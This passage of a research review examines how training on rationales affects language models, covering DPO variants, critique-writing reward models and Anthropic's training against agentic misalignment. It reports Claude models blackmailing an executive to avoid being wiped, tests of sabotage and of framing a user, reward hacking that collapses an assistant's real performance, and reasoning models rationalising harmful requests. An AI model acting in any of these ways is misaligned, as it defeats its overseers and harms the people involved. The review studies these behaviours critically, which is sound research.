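The choice of words in a rationale mattered more than their order. Wadhwa and colleagues estimated how strongly each token in a rationale affected a model's answer and kept only the most influential ones. GPT-2 trained with these tokens after the answer scored 71.3% on the common-sense questions, slightly more than with full rationales, and shuffling the tokens made almost no difference. With words chosen by Word2Vec, an older method of representing word meanings, it scored 63.8%, hardly better than with no rationale.

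Extra computation can account for only part of the benefit. When the team replaced the rationale before the answer with meaningless placeholder tokens, GPT-2 improved with up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and declined. It never did better than with real rationales. Training with rationales also made the answer form earlier inside the network. In 80% of the correct outputs the team examined, GPT-2 trained with rationales after the answer gave the right label a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 onwards. The version trained on answers alone didn't reach that level until layer 44.

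A rationale after the verdict may therefore work like a few extra labels. In the record about Daniel, the words "trainees", "harassed" and "misleads" would connect the request to the choice whatever order they appeared in. That could be useful, but the improvement would not be evidence that the model had learned the argument. This account would also fit the damage that Just and colleagues saw when they swapped rationales between items, because a swapped rationale is fluent but contains the wrong words.

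### Room to work before answering

A rationale placed before the answer can give the model intermediate results to use in producing that answer, which one placed afterwards can't. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation may not fit into the step that produces a single number. If the model first writes "12 × 7 = 84", it can use the 84 when producing later tokens.

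The price is that the answer now depends on whatever the model wrote. With $x$ for the question, $r$ for a possible rationale and $y$ for the answer,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time after sound reasoning and 5% of the time after unsound reasoning. On hard maths problems, it reasons soundly 60% of the time, so its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%. That is a large gain if it would score only 10% without reasoning. On an easy classification task, it reasons soundly 85% of the time and scores 81.5%, so reasoning lowers its accuracy if it would score 90% without it.

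On real tasks, too, rationales help in some cases and hurt in others. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with a GPT-3.5 rationale before each answer. They kept only rationales that had led to the correct answer. Adding rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks, including a 9-point drop on QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four sets of maths problems, including 51 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions.

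The team read 100 items that the model got wrong with rationales but right without them. The reasoning was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18, and just repeated the question in 23. One item was a news story about the computer company Sun Microsystems postponing a conference. The rationale focused on the company's decisions and gave the category as business, but the correct label was science and technology.

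Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with equally long strings of meaningless tokens to separate the effects of content and length. They tried this on three language tasks where rationales had lowered accuracy, and accuracy returned to the level of training on answers alone. The harm therefore came from the rationales' content rather than their length. They didn't run the test on maths problems, so it can't show how much of the gain there came from extra computation and how much from useful intermediate results.

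Rationales improved accuracy more on harder tasks, whether the team measured difficulty by the answer-only model's accuracy or by the length of Llama 2's own rationales. The link with accuracy is partly automatic, because a model that already scores 95% on a task can't gain 40 points. But that limit can't explain why rationales lowered accuracy on so many easier tasks.

Reasoning text can also teach a way of working that carries over to other subjects. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 20,000 maths problems with long reasoning traces, then trained them on the same problems with the traces cut out, leaving a step-by-step summary and the final answer. The table shows scores for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

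| Test | Before training | Without the traces | With the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 14.7% | 17.0% | 66.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 44.1% | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 71.7% | 68.9% |

The final answers match, so the traces must have produced the difference, but the traces also gave the model many more tokens to learn from and taught it to write more at test time. Subject knowledge seems to explain little of the difference. Training on traces from a simple arithmetic game raised the same model's score on another maths test, MATH500, to 91.5%, compared with 82.4% after training on the varied maths problems without traces. Ren and colleagues think habits such as checking and backtracking carried over.

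The models reasoned better but became less resistant to harmful requests, and their resistance fell much more with the traces than without them. Some models reasoned that a harmful request was "for educational purposes" and then complied. Space to reason lets a model weigh the trainees' safety against loyalty to Daniel, but it also lets the model justify complying with a harmful request.

### Content that the answers lack

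Two rationales can be equally fluent even if only one names the reason for the choice. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether naming the reason matters, using pictures of everyday objects. In earlier experiments, people had picked the odd one out of three objects 4.7 million times. Researchers had summarised these choices with 66 dimensions, such as "metallic or artificial" and "animal-related", and used each object's scores on them to predict which two of any three objects people would find most alike.

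To find the dimension behind a choice, the team removed each one in turn and measured how far the prediction moved:

$$\Delta_d = \big|\,p(i,j) - p_{-d}(i,j)\,\big|$$

Here $p(i,j)$ is the predicted probability that people pair objects $i$ and $j$, and $p_{-d}(i,j)$ is the same probability without dimension $d$. If removing "food-related" lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.45 and no other removal changes it by more than 0.10, the team treats food as the reason for the choice. A language model then wrote a rationale around that dimension, and the team fine-tuned image-reading models to produce the rationale and then the choice.

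| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, reasons step by step | 53.4% |
| Fine-tuned on generic reasoning | 47.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the name of the dimension alone | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned on rationales that use the dimension | 56.8% |

Including reasoning in the training data was not enough to improve the model. Generic reasoning lowered its score by nearly six points, while rationales built on the human dimensions raised it by more than three. Guessing would score 33.3%, and inconsistency in people's own choices limits any model to about 68.7%.

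The low score for the dimension's name alone is harder to interpret, because that version lacked the full rationale and also gave the model little room to reason before answering. The original model scored only 41.5% when it had to answer at once. The experiment also lacks the most basic comparison, because the team used a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for training on choices alone. That model scored 56.6% before fine-tuning, 56.2% after training on choices alone, and 59.3% with the full rationales. No model was trained on every version, and the training settings list a single seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training.

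A separate judge model rated 93% of the rationales as using the assigned dimension but only 70% as logically valid. One example in the paper compares a corset, some bacon and a piggy bank. The reasoning given is that bacon is food and the other two have little to do with food, yet the conclusion is that the corset is the odd one out. Training on the rationales still helped, and rationales written by a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave almost the same result (56.5%). This suggests that the benefit came more from pointing the model to the right dimension than from the argument. Rationales written around a randomly chosen dimension would have tested this directly.

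Naming the dimension in the original model's prompt did not substitute for training. Agreement fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, partly because the model often listed irrelevant attributes until it ran out of space. Training also teaches a model whatever the rationales contain. Two of the 66 dimensions are stereotypes of femininity and masculinity, and rationales built on them would teach a model to sort objects by those stereotypes.

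In preference data, the equivalent of generic reasoning is stock praise such as "this response is more responsible and better balanced". A specific rationale gives the consideration that should decide similar cases, as in "The new firm would rely on that line when it puts trainees under him".

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A developer who trains one model with rationales and another without them can learn whether adding the rationales helped, but not why. Finding out why requires more versions of the data. Each version below keeps the prompt and the chosen response about Daniel and changes only the added text.

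| Added text | If the real rationale does no better than this version |
|---|---|
| None | The rationale has no measurable effect on this test |
| Neutral text of the same length, such as a restatement of the request | Extra text may explain any gain |
| The rationale's words in random order | The key words may be enough without the argument |
| Generic praise of the same length | Naming the specific reason may add nothing |
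| A rationale written for another pair | The style of a rationale may be enough |

These comparisons are informative only if the developer keeps other things the same:

- **Prompts.** Adding a purpose to the request can change what the same response teaches, as the insecure code showed. Any new context should appear in every version.
- **Final choices.** A model that writes a rationale may also improve the response. The developer should write the responses first and attach the rationales afterwards, and if a filter drops items with bad rationales, the same items should go from every version.
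- **Token count.** A rationale of 99 tokens before a one-token answer leaves the answer with 1% of the weight when the loss is averaged over tokens. Neutral text of equal length controls for this.
- **Teacher model.** The same model should write the responses and all the kinds of rationale. Otherwise a stronger writer, or one whose style is closer to the trained model's own, could explain the result.
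- **Seeds.** Each version needs several training runs, with the same set of seeds for every version.

A developer can also match the token count by adding examples to the version without rationales, but the result then depends on whether those examples are new or repeated. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over 2,500 problems with one pass over 20,000, using the same number of training steps. The model scored 61.7% on AIME after the repeated passes and 48.0% after the single pass. A developer should therefore report both the number of examples and the number of passes.

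The length of training can change whether long traces help or hurt. After one pass over them, Ren and colleagues' model was better at maths but worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the original model at both. Tuning can also change the size of an effect. When Zhu and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and number of passes, the loss on QQP shrank from 9.2 points to 4.7, though none of the effects they rechecked changed direction. Developers should give each version the same amount of tuning and compare several checkpoints instead of just the last one.

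### How many test runs a comparison needs

Even a well-matched comparison can miss a real effect if the test is too small. Suppose that training on choices alone gives a misaligned-behaviour rate of 15%, and that adding rationales lowers it to 10%. The number of independent test runs needed for each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{\Big(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

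where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. For a 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With $p_1 = 0.15$ and $p_2 = 0.10$,

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.468 + 0.84 \times 0.466)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 685$$

With 200 runs per version, the power is only about 33%, so about two out of three such experiments would find no significant difference. Failing to find a benefit from rationales in a test of that size is weak evidence that they have none. Large effects take fewer runs to detect. A fall from 15% to 3%, like the one in Anthropic's experiment with ethical reasoning, needs only about 90 per version.

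The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario usually aren't. With $m$ runs per scenario and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of runs is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 35 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 4.4, so a requirement of 685 runs rises to about 3,000. Testing both versions on the same scenarios offsets part of this increase, because a scenario that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Adding new scenarios is generally better than repeating old ones.

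The figure of 685 also doesn't account for variation between training runs. Two models trained on identical data with different seeds can show misaligned behaviour at different rates, and more testing of the same two models can't show how much of a gap is due to the seeds. If the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the difference between two single models has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points before any testing error, so a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

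With that much variation, detecting the 5-point difference with 80% power takes at least six training runs per version, however many times the developer tests each model. By the same approximation, ten training runs per version would need about 160 independent tests of each model. E and colleagues report margins of about 0.3 points from more than 450,000 test items, but these account only for uncertainty from the choice of items. A second training run would have shown more than another 450,000 items about whether their three-point gain was reliable.

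## Rationales in preference optimisation and reward models

Most experiments on how explanation text works used questions with a single right answer. With preference pairs, developers can use rationales to train either the assistant or the reward model that scores its answers. Just and colleagues tested the first option by adding rationales to DPO.

### Adding a rationale to the DPO loss

Their derivation treats each record as two facts about a judge, who preferred $y_c$ to $y_r$ and gave the reason $r$. The chain rule of probability splits the joint probability of the two:

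$$P(y_c \succ y_r,\ r \mid x) = P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)\; P(r \mid x,\ y_c \succ y_r)$$

Plain DPO already has an expression for the first factor. For the second, the team shows the model in training the prompt and both responses, asks why the chosen one is better, and uses the probability that the model assigns to the rationale. Taking negative logs turns the product into a sum:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\ y_c \succ y_r)$$

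The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the rationale counts. The chain rule gives $\gamma = 1$, but the team made it adjustable and used 2 in its main tests.

The new term, an SFT loss on the rationale, can easily outweigh the rest of the loss. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO gradient gives each response token a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Each rationale token has a weight of $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 2$ it counts 40 times as much. Averaging the term over a 50-token rationale would reduce this weight to 0.04, but the published formula doesn't do this. Raising $\gamma$ to 10 made little difference, and one Mistral model's win rate over plain DPO stayed between 60% and 66% throughout. This might be because the rationale already dominates at $\gamma = 1$.

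### Results against plain DPO

The team took 12,000 training pairs from each of two synthetic datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback, and trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, generated the rationales for its own training. The team first fine-tuned it on the chosen responses, then used GPT-4o to compare later versions with this supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model on 512 test prompts.

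On Orca, DPO with rationales beat the SFT model about 60% of the time after training on 3,000 pairs. Plain DPO needed 9,000 pairs to match that and then levelled off, while the rationale version reached about 66%. In direct comparisons, the rationale version won more than 60% of the time on both datasets. Rationales also helped ORPO, a related method that needs no reference model. The ORPO version with rationales won 55% of comparisons and lost 43%.

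Not every model benefited from detailed rationales. Zephyr-7B trained on them did about as well as plain DPO, winning 48% to 51% of comparisons depending on $\gamma$. When it trained on general rationales, which gave only high-level reasons, it won 55% to 58%.

The two methods also produced answers of very different lengths:

| Training data | Method | Average output length | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
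| Orca | Plain DPO | 2,021 | 34.9% |
| Orca | With rationales | 364 | 35.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Plain DPO | 2,066 | 31.5% |
| UltraFeedback | With rationales | 1,299 | 33.1% |

The team used TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, to check for made-up answers. The gains there were small, at 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points.

### Shorter answers and a judge that wanted them

The difference in length makes the win rates hard to interpret. The judge, GPT-4o, was told to pick the response that was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", which gave shorter answers an advantage. The rationales often praised concision too, and one faulted a response for "unnecessary details". Just and colleagues observe that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. The rationales may therefore have mainly taught the model to be concise, which the judge was told to reward. That would still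 be an effect of their content, but a much narrower one than teaching the model why people prefer some answers to others.

Plain DPO may also have been an unusually weak baseline. If the output lengths are in characters, the DPO model trained on Orca wrote answers that were, on average, more than twice as long as either the chosen or the rejected responses in that dataset.

A second evaluation partly resolves these doubts. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests instruction following, the average answer lengths of the rationale and plain DPO versions differed by less than 1%. The rationale versions of both Mistral and Llama 3 still had higher win rates, including on a measure that adjusts for length, so concision can't explain the whole benefit. However, the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which is closely related to GPT-4o, and neither evaluation collected human preferences.

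### Swapped and reversed rationales

To test whether the quality of the rationales matters, the team trained one model on detailed rationales moved to the wrong items and another on general rationales rewritten to have the opposite meaning. The model trained on swapped rationales won fewer than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the originals. The one trained on reversed rationales won 10% and lost 87%.

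Wadhwa and colleagues found that shuffling a rationale's words did little harm when the rationale came after the answer. The damage from swapping is compatible with this finding, because swapping replaces the words that belong to an item, while shuffling only reorders them. The results for reversed rationales are harder to reconcile with the idea that only the key words matter, because reversed rationales stay on the same topic. Still, reversing a rationale changes some important words, such as "clear" to "unclear", so this test can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the argument.

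Both controls show that bad rationales hurt, which is weaker than showing that good ones help. The team compared the damaged versions only with the original rationales, never with plain DPO, but the Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of that comparison. If the original version beats plain DPO 60% of the time, and the swapped version loses to the original at least 99% of the time, then the swapped version should beat plain DPO less than 2% of the time. By the same calculation, the reversed version should beat plain DPO about 15% of the time, so either dataset would have been better without rationales.

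The team also did not train a version on neutral text of the same length, such as summaries of the two responses. Mistral wrote its own rationales, so training on them may have helped partly by keeping the model close to its usual way of writing and away from the long answers that plain DPO produced. Summaries written by the same model would also have that effect, but without giving reasons.

Swapping the general rationales would also have been informative. Models trained on these reached a high win rate sooner than models trained on detailed ones, and Just and colleagues suggest this is because the same features, such as clarity and directness, recur across items. Reasons like these would often still fit after a swap. If swapping them did little harm, the model had probably learned a few general rules of style, which would help little in deciding whether a letter should mention a complaint.

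### What the theorem assumes

Just and colleagues also prove a theorem about how well a model generalises from its training data. The model is given the prompt, both responses and the rationale, and predicts which response a judge prefers. The theorem doesn't apply directly to an assistant in ordinary use, which has only the prompt and must write a response.

Its assumptions are also restrictive. Write $Z$ for the preference, $S$ for the prompt and responses, $R$ for the rationale and $\theta$ for the trained model. With $n$ training items, the error from generalising is at most

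$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z)+\delta+\eta_1\big)} \quad\text{with rationales,}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z)+I(\theta;S\mid Z)\big)} \quad\text{without.}$$

$I$ measures shared information, $\sigma$ describes the spread of the loss, and $\delta$ is an upper limit on what the model trained with rationales learns from the prompts and responses ($S$) beyond the preference ($Z$) and rationale. The rationales help if $\delta + \eta_1$ is smaller than $I(\theta;S\mid Z)$, which is what the model trained without rationales learns from the prompts and responses beyond the preference.

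The theorem's guarantee weakens as $\eta_1$ grows, and $\eta_1$ must be at least as large as the uncertainty about the rationale that remains once the preference is known. That uncertainty is almost zero for "The first response is better" but large for a rationale about trainees, references and an HR complaint, because nobody could guess those details from the label. The theorem therefore gives its strongest guarantee for rationales that add almost nothing to the label. Both expressions are also only upper bounds on error, so a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

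### Reward models that read or write critiques

The chain rule works in the other order too:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r,\ r \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\; P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x,\ r)$$

In a reward model that uses a written critique to score a response, the rationale comes before the preference. The critique can influence every score, but the assistant learns only from the score, without access to the critique.

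Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, tested this with 5,000 human-labelled pairs. A language model wrote a short critique of each response without seeing the label or the other response. The team then trained reward models in the usual way on the responses with their critiques added, and matching models on the responses alone. The models trained with critiques also needed them at test time. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, with its four categories weighted equally.

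| Starting model | No critiques | Critiques by Llama 2 7B | By Command R+ | By GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 49.7% | 47.0% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Command 35B, base | 56.5% | 57.3% | 61.4% | 68.0% |
| Command R 35B, already preference-tuned | 69.5% | 61.2% | 61.1% | 70.4% |

Good critiques helped the two base models a lot. For Command R, which had already trained on many preferences, critiques from five of the six writers lowered the average, and those from GPT-4 Turbo raised it by less than a point. The benefit also shrank with more data: critiques by Command R+ made a large difference with 5,000 pairs but almost none with 200,000. A model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques did better than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques, and the paper therefore estimates that one good critique is worth about 40 pairs without critiques.

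That estimate leaves out the help from GPT-4 Turbo at test time. Ye and colleagues argue that the critiques do more than transfer a stronger model's judgements, because Command R+ did badly when it scored the responses directly. But Command R+'s accuracy on reasoning items was 6.7%, when guessing would give 50%. The test counted an item as correct only if the better response had a strictly higher score on a scale of 0 to 10, so many of the failures were probably ties.

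A reward model can instead write its own critiques. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained one in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to reproduce critiques by a much larger one, Llama 3.1 405B.
2. They had the fine-tuned model write new critiques of all the responses, and used these to replace the originals.
3. They added a layer that outputs a score, and trained the model to score the chosen response higher while continuing to write critiques.

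With $c$ for a critique and $\lambda$ for the weight on writing critiques, the loss in the last step is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c,c_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r,c_r)\big) + \lambda\,L_{\text{SFT}}(c_c, c_r)$$

The model might write that the warm letter about Daniel calls him an outstanding mentor despite the upheld complaint. It would then score the letter with that sentence in its context.

On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter model was 4.65 percentage points more accurate than a score-only model with the same base and the same pairs, and the 70-billion-parameter model was 5.84 points more accurate than its score-only equivalent. When the team used the reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, the win rate rose by only 1.84 points for the smaller model and 0.89 for the larger.

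Replacing the larger model's critiques with the reward model's own in the second step was essential. When the team trained the scores on the larger model's critiques instead, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 5.60 points, more than critiques had added. The larger model's critiques were presumably better, but the reward model had to rely on its own when scoring new responses. Developers who train a judge on polished human or machine rationales could face the same mismatch.

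The comparison doesn't show why critiques helped, because the critique-writing models had two advantages over the score-only models. They were trained on thousands of texts by a stronger model, and they could reason before giving each score. Testing a model that was trained on the critiques but had to score without writing one would separate these effects.

Training on rationales can help even without a stronger teacher to write them. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* reports accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and judge models when a model learns from its own filtered critiques. Human-written reasons don't always help. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which covers images as well as text, found no significant gain from training on annotators' brief reasons as written, so the team used enhanced versions.

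### The reasoning reward models of 2025

Later reward models reason at greater length. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that first classifies the request. For a maths or coding problem, it works out its own solution and checks both responses against it. For a chat request, it writes a list of weighted criteria, justifies its choices and then compares the responses.

When values conflict, written weights could be useful because they show which policy the judge applied. A reader could see, for example, that honesty to the new firm counted for 50% and loyalty to Daniel for 20%. However, the training gives little assurance that the weights determine the verdict. Stronger models such as o3 wrote the initial examples to justify labels they had been given. Reinforcement learning then gave a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the written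 criteria.

The best version averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best score-only model. All of that advantage came from one of them:

| Benchmark | Best score-only model (70B) | RM-R1 (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1% | 90.9% |
| RM-Bench | 70.9% | 83.9% |
| RMB | 70.5% | 69.8% |

RM-R1 did especially well on the maths and code in RM-Bench, where working out the answer obviously helps. The two models also had different base models and training data, so the table is much weaker evidence about reasoning than the matched comparisons by Ankner and colleagues. Among smaller models, an 8-billion-parameter score-only model averaged 77.5%, while the comparable 7-billion version of RM-R1 averaged 73.9%. *Think Twice* (2025) likewise found that models that critique before scoring don't consistently beat score-only ones, and that small reasoning models can do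 worse than even the weaker score-only models.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In 2026, several teams asked whether a reward model's reasons matter if its verdicts are right. Lai and colleagues trained copies of the same assistant with two reward models that had almost equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B (74.7%) and Qwen3-14B (74.1%). The assistant trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B earned steadily higher rewards as its performance on other tests collapsed. RRM-32B's reasons didn't match the reference in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A plausible explanation is that the assistant trained with RRM-32B learned to produce whatever superficial features that model was rewarding.

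The team then trained new reward models from Qwen3-14B, rewarding one for correct verdicts and another only when both the verdict and the reasons were right. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the reasons against references written by Gemini 3 Pro. The first two columns below show results on HelpSteer3, and the last shows the average score of an assistant trained with each reward model. The assistant averaged 53.9 before this training.

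| Reward model | Correct verdicts | Of these, reasons that don't match | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Rewarded for verdicts with matching reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

With a smaller reward model, checking the reasons raised the assistant's score by 2.1 points compared with checking only the verdicts, although the reward model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 barely changed. The assistant's gains over its starting scores came from tests of general conversation. In the larger experiment, its maths, science and coding scores all fell slightly.

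Lai and colleagues also report that the assistant's final score correlated at 0.947 with the share of items on which the reward model got both the verdict and the reasons right, but at only 0.366 with verdict accuracy. These correlations are weaker evidence than the matched training runs because they come from only a handful of reward models. One of those models caused the collapse, which could account for much of the difference between the two correlations. Verdict accuracy also ranged only from 73% to 76%, which left little variation to correlate with the final score.

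Wang and colleagues, who had found that rewarding only verdicts led to more one-sided praise, ran a similar comparison with reasons written by people. They multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for matching the human reasons, so a judge needed both to earn a reward. Compared with training on verdicts alone, this raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The team then used the larger reward models to train an assistant, which scored 69.1% on creative writing if its reward model had learned from the reasons and 62.0% if not. On hard prompts the difference was 2 points, within the margin of error.

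Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. The improvement in reasoning also transferred poorly to new material. The share of human reasons that the judge matched rose by 12 percentage points over the untrained model on HelpSteer3, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing. Training on verdicts alone lowered the share on creative writing by 7 points, so the main benefit of rewarding reasons outside the training domain was to prevent a decline.

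Measuring the share of a human's reasons that a judge matches can also favour judges that list many reasons. A judge that gives ten reasons, including all four of the human's, scores 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore limited each judge to a fixed number of reasons in their evaluation. *EnGRICH* (2026) and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) use the F1 score, which penalises surplus reasons and would give this judge 0.57.

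Sun and colleagues check whether each rationale is valid and consistent with its verdict, without using reference reasons. They sample several judgements of the same pair, keep those with the correct verdict, and train the judge to prefer the better-justified ones. They report that the trained judge is more accurate and gives better rationales than strong existing judges on several benchmarks.

Reference reasons are a particular problem when values conflict. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that different reasons can support the same verdict, but argue that this rarely matters in practice because the strongest models mostly agree with the references. Their evidence comes from general preference data, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references. One person might prefer the shorter of the two honest letters about Daniel because it protects his privacy, and another because HR has already dealt with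 the complaint. A reward model trained to match only the first person's reasons would learn to treat the second person's as mistakes.

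## Anthropic's tests of training on reasons and on actions

*Teaching Claude Why* tested whether training on reasons changes how an assistant acts when it has a goal and could reach it dishonestly. An assistant in that situation has to choose its own actions, whereas a reward model judges other models' responses. Kutasov and colleagues published the work in May 2026 as a technical post, along with a shorter version on Anthropic's main website.

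### The tests and the models

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described a test in which a model plays Alex, an AI that handles email for a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. The model reads in the inbox that Kyle, a new executive, is having an affair, and that he will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install a replacement with other goals. Other emails suggest that colleagues have failed to change his mind and that nobody above him can be reached in time, so blackmail looks like the only way to stop him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%.

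Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes two tests added later, in which a model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. For most of their comparisons, Kutasov and colleagues report the average rate of misaligned behaviour across the three tests, which was 22% for Sonnet 4 before any extra training. The 22% isn't comparable with the 79%, because it covers two more tests and many variants of each scenario.

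Most of the experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the blackmail study, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the test. However, Anthropic had trained the finished Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the tests. The main comparison used Sonnet 4, which had no such training.

### Declining with and without ethical deliberation

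The team began with training data that closely resembled the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of honeypots, scenarios that give the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In a honeypot version of the running example, the assistant would handle references for Daniel's employer, with orders to find new jobs for departing staff and the ability to delete the complaint from Daniel's file.

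A judge model discarded every transcript in which the assistant took the unethical option. Training on the remaining 10,000 or so, about 30 million tokens, lowered the misaligned-behaviour rate only to 15%. Choosing transcripts by their score from Anthropic's preference model, the reward model it used in training Claude, worked even less well. The team thinks this model, like Claude at the time, was poor at identifying good behaviour in such settings.

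The team sampled new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, applied the same filter, and removed the instructions before training. It tried several sets of instructions, and the best one led to the rate of about 3%. Increasing the data from about 29 million tokens to 85 million lowered the rate to about 1%.

The two posts describe this change differently. In the short one, Kutasov and colleagues attribute the 3% to "rewriting the responses to also include deliberation of the model's values and ethics". That sounds as if a model added reasons to existing answers, leaving the decision and much of the wording unchanged. According to the technical post, the assistant wrote new answers under new instructions, so any part of them could differ from the originals. The technical post also includes the instructions and is probably the more accurate account.

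Besides asking for reasons, the best version of those instructions describes an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, opposes deception, works within established rules, objects openly to unjust ones and leaves final decisions to humans. Training a model on the resulting answers, with the instructions removed, teaches it to behave as if they were still there. That could reduce blackmail even if the answers never explained anything.

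Two sample responses in the technical post show how much else changed. In the one written under the best instructions, the assistant lists its ethical obligations, then plans to finish its assigned work, document the situation, object to the unfair measurement of its performance, and raise the matter through proper channels. One listed obligation, to be "explicitly opposed to deception", nearly repeats the deleted instructions. The response written without those instructions comes from a different scenario. The assistant also refuses there, and explains that sabotage would compromise its integrity and might create unpredictable risks. So the plain transcripts already contained some reasons, and the better ones had more deliberation and a different plan of action.

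The team also tried narrower instructions, each covering one theme, such as communicating reasoning clearly, honesty, or deference to humans. The combined version worked better than any of them, which suggests that asking for clear reasoning was more effective when the instruction also asked for particular values. Another variant put a prompt about stopping at nothing before well-behaved responses during training, and according to the appendix this reduced misconduct by more. If the responses were otherwise the same, the reasons had not changed, so the gain came from the contrast between prompt and response.

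The filter may also have left the datasets with different scenarios. If the assistant without extra instructions took the unethical option in 22% of the generated scenarios, as it did in the tests, the filter would remove those transcripts, and with them many of the most tempting scenarios. Under the added instructions, the assistant would resist in more of those scenarios, so more of them would stay in the data. The team repeated some of the measurements with every dataset cut to exactly 8,000 transcripts and got similar results. This rules out the number of examples as the explanation, but the datasets may still not cover the same scenarios.

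Chance is a less serious worry. If the rate varied by 3 percentage points between training runs, as in the earlier calculation, a 12-point gap would be nearly three standard deviations. But the 3% result probably looks slightly better than it should, because the team chose the best of several sets of instructions using the same tests that produced it.

Both posts head these results with the claim that the reasons matter more than the actions. I think the experiment supports a narrower claim, that two sets of transcripts can have very different effects even when both show the right choice. To credit the reasons, the team would have needed some of the controls described earlier, such as attaching irrelevant or wrong reasons to the same responses. The simplest addition would be to cut the ethical deliberation from the transcripts that produced the 3% rate and train again. If the rate stayed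 near 3%, the deliberation would have mattered little.

Human validation would have helped too. The judge model checked only whether the assistant had taken the unethical option, and nobody reports having people rate whether the reasons were sound. People could also have counted how many bad transcripts the judge missed. If it missed 5% of them, and 22% of the original responses were bad, about 140 of the 10,000 plain transcripts would have shown misconduct. Instructions that made misconduct rarer would have left fewer of these transcripts in the data, which alone could explain some of the gap.

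### Advice on users' dilemmas

Training on near-copies of a test can improve the test result without fixing the underlying behaviour. The team therefore built a second dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In each item, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight. The table uses the request about Daniel as an invented example because it fits this description.

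| Step | What the pipeline does | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Split the constitution into sections | A passage on honesty towards third parties |
| 2 | Generate a scenario in which a user needs help with a difficult problem | A colleague with an upheld complaint wants a reference |
| 3 | Draft the prompt | A tidy message that opens with the user's name and gives the whole history |
| 4 | Review and rewrite the prompt | The shorter message in the record |
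| 5 | Sample a response under added instructions to follow the constitution | A reply that declines the line about junior staff and drafts a plain letter |
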